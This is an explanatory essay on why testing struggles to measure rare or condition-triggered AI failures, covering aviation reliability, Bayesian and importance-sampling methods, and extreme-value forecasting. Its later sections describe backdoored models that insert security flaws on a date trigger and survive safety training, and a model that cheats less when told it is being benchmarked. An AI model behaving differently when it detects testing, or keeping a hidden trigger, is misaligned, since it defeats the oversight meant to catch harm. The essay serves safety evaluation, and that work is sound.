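Red teams can find flaws that ordinary conversations seldom expose, but their success rates don't measure how often those flaws will harm anyone. Random samples measure frequency, but even a very large one will probably miss a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, and it will miss any failure that happens only in situations outside the sampling frame.

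### One failure in 10 million conversations

Suppose a chatbot gives fatal safety advice in one of every 10 million conversations, on average. The chance that a random sample of a million conversations includes at least one case is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

So about nine times out of ten, the testers will find nothing. They would need about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing a case, by the same arithmetic as the zero-failure bound. After release, a billion conversations would produce about 100 cases. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, who would have a billion conversations in a week if each started two.

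A clean sample of a million is also weak evidence that the fault is absent. Testers who thought there was a 50% chance that the chatbot had this fault before seeing the sample should still put the chance at 47.5% afterwards.

This would matter less if rare failures did no more harm than common ones. Suppose the chatbot also gets refunds wrong, with these invented costs:

| Failure | Rate | Cost per case | Expected cost per million conversations |
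|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refund | 1 in 1,000 | €20 | €20,000 |
| Fatal advice | 1 in 10 million | €10 million | €1,000,000 |

Fatal advice accounts for 98% of the expected cost. But nine samples in ten contain only wrong refunds, which gives an estimate of about €20,000, a fiftieth of the true figure. A sample with one death gives an estimate of about €10 million, ten times too high. Samples of this size give the right figure only when the estimates from many of them are averaged.

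The rate can also rise after release. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that very rare inputs can become much more common when use changes, especially if someone chooses them on purpose. Suppose one odd sentence makes the chatbot pay refunds to strangers. Passengers may type it by chance in only one of 10 million conversations, but if somebody posts it online, thousands of people may type it the same day.

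### Why testing alone can't establish very low rates

Aviation engineers ran into this problem decades ago. A common requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met this requirement would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, according to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993).

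In the same year, two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, calculated how long it would take to test software to this standard. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would take 114 years on average, and one failure is far too few for a precise estimate.

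Programmers usually fix faults as they find them, so a program's failure rate tends to fall during testing. Butler and Finelli extrapolated this trend using data from an earlier experiment, in which six bug fixes reduced one program's failure rate from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the flight standard, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of running the program.

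Progress slows because testers tend to find the most frequent faults first. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a military-style command and control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of operation. A chatbot could also have many rare faults. If it has 100 separate faults that each appear once in 10 million conversations, a sample of a million will reveal nine or ten of them. Fixing those will leave about 90.

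Another strategy is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. If the versions fail independently, the chance that two fail together is tiny. Butler and Finelli object that nobody can test whether the failures are independent. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If failures are independent, a given pair will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If joint failures actually occur once in 10 million hours, a hundred years of testing would still probably show none, and the engineers would think the system hundreds of times safer than it is.

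When John Knight and Nancy Leveson measured joint failures by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A company that uses one language model to check another's answers should expect the same problem, since models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

Littlewood and Strigini also asked what an observer with no other knowledge of a system should conclude from a perfect test. If the system has run for a time t₀ without failing, the chance that it runs for a further time t is

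t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a million conversations without a failure, the chance that the next million will also have none is 50%, and the chance that the next billion will have none is 0.1%. An observer needs good reasons from before the test to be much more confident than this.

A good record with earlier products provides only a little assurance about the next one. If a development process has succeeded n times out of n, an observer with no other information should give the next attempt a (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of success. After ten successful releases, that is about 92%, which is modest confidence when failure would be catastrophic. The formula assumes that the next product resembles the previous ones.

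Computers have since become much faster, so testers can now simulate far more hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reply that the uncertainty then lies in the simulator and in the program that decides whether each result was correct. They also reject a conclusion some readers had drawn from their first paper, that no software can ever be shown to fail less often than some fixed rate. The limit depends on the system and on what other evidence engineers can collect about it.

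### What earlier evidence can add

Bayesian statistics can combine test results with earlier evidence. An ordinary Bayesian calculation starts from a prior, which assigns a plausibility to every possible failure rate. If few or no failures occur in the test, the result depends heavily on the details of the prior, and nobody can justify all of them.

Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less. In the version that Zhao and colleagues developed for self-driving cars, engineers need to defend only one main statement, such as "we are 90% confident that the car's death rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate". They also set a floor, a death rate too low for any real car to beat. The method then uses whichever prior gives the least favourable answer among all those that fit these statements.

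If nobody has died in the test, the least favourable prior contains just two possibilities. Either the car exactly meets its goal (90%), or it is very slightly worse than a human driver (10%). The odds in the car's favour are therefore 9 to 1 before the test. Driving n miles without a death multiplies them by

e^(n(p − ε))

where p is the human death rate per mile and ε is the goal. To be 95% sure that the car is at least as safe as a human driver, the engineers need odds of 19 to 1, so the miles only have to multiply the odds by about 2.1. That takes 69 million miles, compared with RAND's 275 million, which would multiply the odds by 20.

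The same method can also require more miles than RAND's calculation. If the engineers start with only 10% confidence that the car meets its goal, they need 476 million miles. For the chatbot, testers who start with 90% confidence that it fails at most once in a billion conversations would need about 7.5 million conversations without a failure, instead of 30 million, to support a claimed failure rate of one in 10 million.

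The saving is justified only if the engineers have good reasons for the 90%. Those reasons can't come from the test miles, because that would count the same evidence twice. Zhao and colleagues suggest a simple backup system that brings the car to a safe stop without using machine learning, so that engineers can check it by conventional methods. To turn those checks into a percentage, the engineers need to know what share of similar systems that passed similar checks later proved free of dangerous faults. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that the industry wasn't collecting such records. A confident report from the design team isn't enough, because expensive analyses that support claims of very rare accidents are often wrong, as Strigini notes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (2025).

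A language model is harder to back up this way. The rail company could verify that a rule forwards every message containing "tracks" to staff, but it would still have to show that passengers in danger use that word.

The method becomes very strict after a death. By Zhao and colleagues' formula, one death raises the required distance from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, whereas the ordinary calculation requires about 435 million. Under the least favourable prior, a car that meets its goal is now almost perfect, which makes a death very hard to explain. Waymo's cars have already been in two fatal crashes, so the 69 million figure can't apply to them, whoever was at fault.

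Zhao and colleagues also offer a compromise between restarting the mileage count after a software update and ignoring the update. Suppose version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the engineers are 99% confident that version B is no worse. Version B then needs to drive about 19 million miles without a death. If they are only 80% confident, it needs 170 million, which is more than version A needed, because the original 90% confidence was about A.

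### Drawing dangerous situations more often

Importance sampling extracts more information from each test. Testers draw dangerous situations much more often than they occur in real use, then give each result a weight that corrects for this. The estimate is

failure rate ≈ (1/n) × Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] × F(xᵢ)

Here p(x) is the probability of situation x in real use, q(x) is its probability in the test, and F(x) is 1 if the system fails and 0 if it doesn't.

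In the rail company's operational profile, one message in 100,000 reports a child on the tracks. Suppose the testers run 10,000 conversations and make half of them reports of this kind. Each report then has a weight of (1/100,000)/(1/2), or 1/50,000. If the chatbot mishandles 50 of the 5,000 reports, the estimated failure rate is

(1/10,000) × 50 × (1/50,000) = 1 in 10 million

Ordinary random sampling would need about 500 million conversations to produce 50 such failures.

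The testers learn a lot about reports of children on the tracks but very little about rare failures elsewhere, which is the method's main weakness. Each of the 5,000 ordinary conversations in the other half of the test has a weight of about 2, so a single failure among them would add 1 in 5,000 to the estimate, which is 2,000 times the original figure. The testers also have to know p. If reports of children on the tracks are three times as common as they think, the true failure rate is three times the estimate.

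*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) used importance sampling to speed up driving tests. In the simulator, the surrounding cars mostly drive as people do. At selected moments, one of them makes a move likely to cause trouble, with a probability that the researchers know and can correct for. A program learns when to make these moves. Since nearly all driving is uneventful, the team trained the program only on the critical moments, which in one experiment meant discarding 99.3% of the time steps.

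Each basic test covered 400 metres of a two-lane highway. The car crashed about once in 6 million tests in natural simulated traffic and about once in 300 in the hostile traffic. After weighting, the hostile tests gave the same crash rate as the natural ones, within the margin of error, and a similar mix of crash types and severities. To reach the same precision, the team needed about 91,000 hostile tests instead of 190 million natural ones. On a simulated German roundabout, it needed about 3,800 instead of 8.9 million. The team also drove a real car on two test tracks while its software reacted to simulated traffic.

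But the natural traffic in this comparison was itself simulated from records of human driving. The agreement shows that the weighting works, but it doesn't show that the car would crash at the simulated rate on a real road. If the driving records contain no freeway construction zones, the model assigns them a probability of zero, and weighting can't correct for their absence.

Choosing the dangerous moves also requires a guess about how the tested car will react. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) combines several stand-in models of the car and adjusts the mix to match the real car more closely. If the stand-ins are poor, the estimate is still right on average as long as every dangerous situation has some chance of being selected, but it may take many more tests to become precise.

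Finding p is even harder for language models because nobody can write down the probability of a particular conversation in real use. Companies can estimate how often broad classes of conversation occur, as in the rail example, but the estimated failure rate depends on how well the test conversations in each class resemble the real ones.

### Extrapolating from the highest scores

A model that answers a query safely in a test may still give a dangerous answer to the same query later, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. The same message could produce a refusal 9,999 times and dangerous instructions once. Jones, Tong and colleagues call the chance of a bad answer to a given query its elicitation probability (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025). It gives testers a number for every query, even when no answer in the test was bad.

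Jones and colleagues use the riskiest queries in a small test to forecast the riskiest one in a much larger set. They rely on extreme value theory, which hydrologists use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. If p is a query's elicitation probability, they calculate the score

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

They then fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extending the line gives the forecast. In practice, this means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the exponent of the highest probability by the same proportion. In an invented example where the exponent falls by a third each time:

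| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 60 |

According to the forecast, one query among 100,000 may fail about once in every 60 times someone sends it. A company that tested 1,000 queries once each would almost certainly see no failures.

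To check the method, the team had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the test sizes they tried. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores did so 72% of the time.

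A factor of ten is a wide margin, and a line through ten points can change a lot if one of them changes. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because measuring every harmful answer would have required many more samples. The longest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but they couldn't check a forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion, which is a factor of a million.

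The forecast also assumes that the larger set comes from the same source as the small one, and that its worst failures follow the same pattern. This is plausible for thousands of variations on one dangerous question, but less so for a chatbot that handles almost everything well but misreads one station's name as an instruction. Unless that name appears in the test, the ten highest scores will contain no evidence of the fault.

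### Estimating rare outputs from inside a model

In 2024, Wu and Hilton of the Alignment Research Center set out to estimate very low probabilities directly. They chose a problem small enough to check: how often a small language model, given random strings of text from a known source, ranks one particular word or word fragment first. They ran the model on over 4 billion strings to find the true probabilities, and picked targets whose probabilities were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They then allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs of the model.

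One group of methods used importance sampling, searching for inputs that raise the target's score. The other group extrapolated from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The best extrapolation method split each activation into two uncorrelated parts and combined every first part with every second part, turning 65,000 real cases into more than 4 billion artificial ones. Both groups beat plain random sampling, and importance sampling did best.

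Wu and Hilton still saw a reason to pursue the second approach: a search has to find an input that causes the failure, which can be practically impossible. Their example is a model that scrambles its input with a cryptographic hash function. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen result, but the probability of that result is easy to calculate because every result is about equally likely.

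Later work found problems with both approaches. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that the searches often returned an estimate of zero for the rarest targets. The recombination method never returned zero, but it tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest targets. It recombines two parts of an activation, which can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other.

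Their own method divides one very unlikely event into a chain of more likely ones. It starts with typical activations, keeps those in which the target comes closest to first place, generates variations on them, and repeats. A one-in-10-million event might take seven steps, each with a chance of about one in ten, and multiplying the seven chances gives the estimate. On the same test problems, this method was less biased than recombination, but its errors varied more from one target to another. Some estimates were far too low because the formula for typical activations didn't fit extreme ones. An auditor who worries most about missing a catastrophe might therefore prefer recombination, which errs on the high side.

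All these experiments used models with at most four layers and looked at a single output token, whereas a harmful plan may take an agent hundreds of steps. Parulekar and Liu describe a method by Angell and colleagues that covers whole answers. It alters a model's activations to make unsafe answers common, then uses importance weights to calculate how often the unaltered model would give them. But it handles only one fixed query at a time, so it can't find queries that testers didn't think to try.

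### Failures that wait for a condition

The methods so far deal with rare failures. A selective failure may instead happen every time a certain condition is met and never otherwise. Volkswagen's software was a real example, but it failed in ordinary driving, so almost any long trip would expose it. Live sampling works well against selective failures whose condition is this common.

Sampling doesn't work if the condition that triggers a failure hasn't yet occurred anywhere. Suppose the rail company's chatbot can only answer questions through December, and in January the company lets it pay refunds by itself. Testers can't learn from December's conversations how it will use that power. A failure might also depend on the date. If a fault affects only conversations from 2027, no sample of the 2026 logs will contain it, however large. Increasing the sample from a million conversations to a billion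 would lower the zero-failure bound a thousandfold, but the bound would still be valid only for 2026.

A sample can also miss a failure that occurs only after a cue that testing has ended. Replayed ordinary ChatGPT conversations give a model few signs of a test, but they may also lack the cue that triggers the failure, such as evidence that nobody can switch the model off.

Researchers have deliberately built models with hidden triggers to study this problem. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour. Training the models on attacks designed to provoke the behaviour could teach them to recognise the real trigger more precisely, so they misbehaved less often in tests but still responded to it.

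A tester who sampled prompts dated 2023 would have found nothing, however many they drew. A trigger can also be a string of characters that no user would type by chance. There are about 209 billion possible strings of eight lower-case letters, so a random sample of conversations is very unlikely to contain the trigger.

Because the researchers planted the trigger in these experiments, the results show that a trigger can survive safety training, but not that ordinary training produces one. But weaker forms of selective behaviour arise without anyone planting them. Claude Fable 5.2, for instance, cheated much less often when peralice's prompt identified the task as part of a benchmark. A developer who always included that line would have underestimated the cheating.

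Wu and Hilton suggest using low-probability estimation to detect a model that behaves well only in training. Testers would define a range of inputs so wide that any situation after release has at least a tiny probability, then estimate the chance of a catastrophic action within it. They would have to define catastrophe so strictly that the model couldn't meet the definition by accident. This approach would bring conditions missing from ordinary samples into the sampling frame, where a good estimator could in principle detect them. So far, the estimators work only on very small models, and testers would still have to make the range wide enough.

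### Covering part of the gap

Developers can also look for the condition itself, or limit the damage if they miss it. They can inspect a model's internals for signs that it distinguishes tests from real use or is withholding something. This could reveal a tendency before the model acts on it. A neural network spreads what it has learned over billions of numbers, so it has no written rules to read, as Volkswagen's software did. Inspection therefore depends on the tools being able to recognise the relevant pattern, and on the pattern being active when investigators look. Researchers can try their tools on models with planted triggers, but a tendency that developed by itself may look different inside the model.

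Stress tests create the suspected condition artificially. Testers can change the date, give the model pretend access to a bank account, or tell it that monitoring has ended. These tests work only if testers guess the right condition and the model responds as it would to the real thing. The second requirement can easily fail, since GPT-6 Astra usually described the tool results in AISI's simulated attack scenarios as fabricated. Automated searches for bad behaviour can also look in the wrong place, as Jones and colleagues point out, or find failures too rare to matter.

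Stress tests are more informative in other fields of engineering. A bridge that holds twice its normal load will also hold the normal load, because stress and damage are regularly related. Littlewood and Strigini argue that software usually lacks this regularity, because particular combinations of events cause its failures. A chatbot may still fail on a polite message after withstanding a thousand hostile ones.

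Limits on what a system can do make a failure less harmful, but not less likely. If separate software caps the chatbot's refunds at €500 a day, a hidden fault can't empty the company's account overnight. Such a cap is simple enough to verify, and it works even against faults nobody anticipated. It can fail if the model has a way around it or if many small actions can add up to a large harm. It also doesn't prevent bad advice, and tighter limits make a system less useful.

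Staged release adds users or permissions a few at a time, so new conditions first occur on a small scale. Jones and colleagues propose tracking the highest elicitation probability during use, which could warn a company before the first bad answer. Staging works only if the failure appears in an early stage, someone notices it, and the company can undo the damage. A fault that depends on the date would appear at every stage at once, and one that depends on full permissions would appear only at the last stage. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) mention the related option of setting a looser safety requirement for the first period of use. They consider this a social and political decision about acceptable risk, which engineers shouldn't disguise as a technical finding.

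A company might use all four methods and multiply their failure rates to estimate how often all of them would miss a dangerous fault. If each misses it 10% of the time and they fail independently, all four will miss it only once in 10,000 times. But Butler and Finelli's objection to redundant software applies here too, because a model that reliably recognises tests could pass both the stress tests and the first stages of release for the same reason. Limits on permissions are less exposed to this problem, because they don't rely on the model behaving well. People still have to set them up correctly, though, and in the cybersecurity tests they accidentally gave Claude models internet access.
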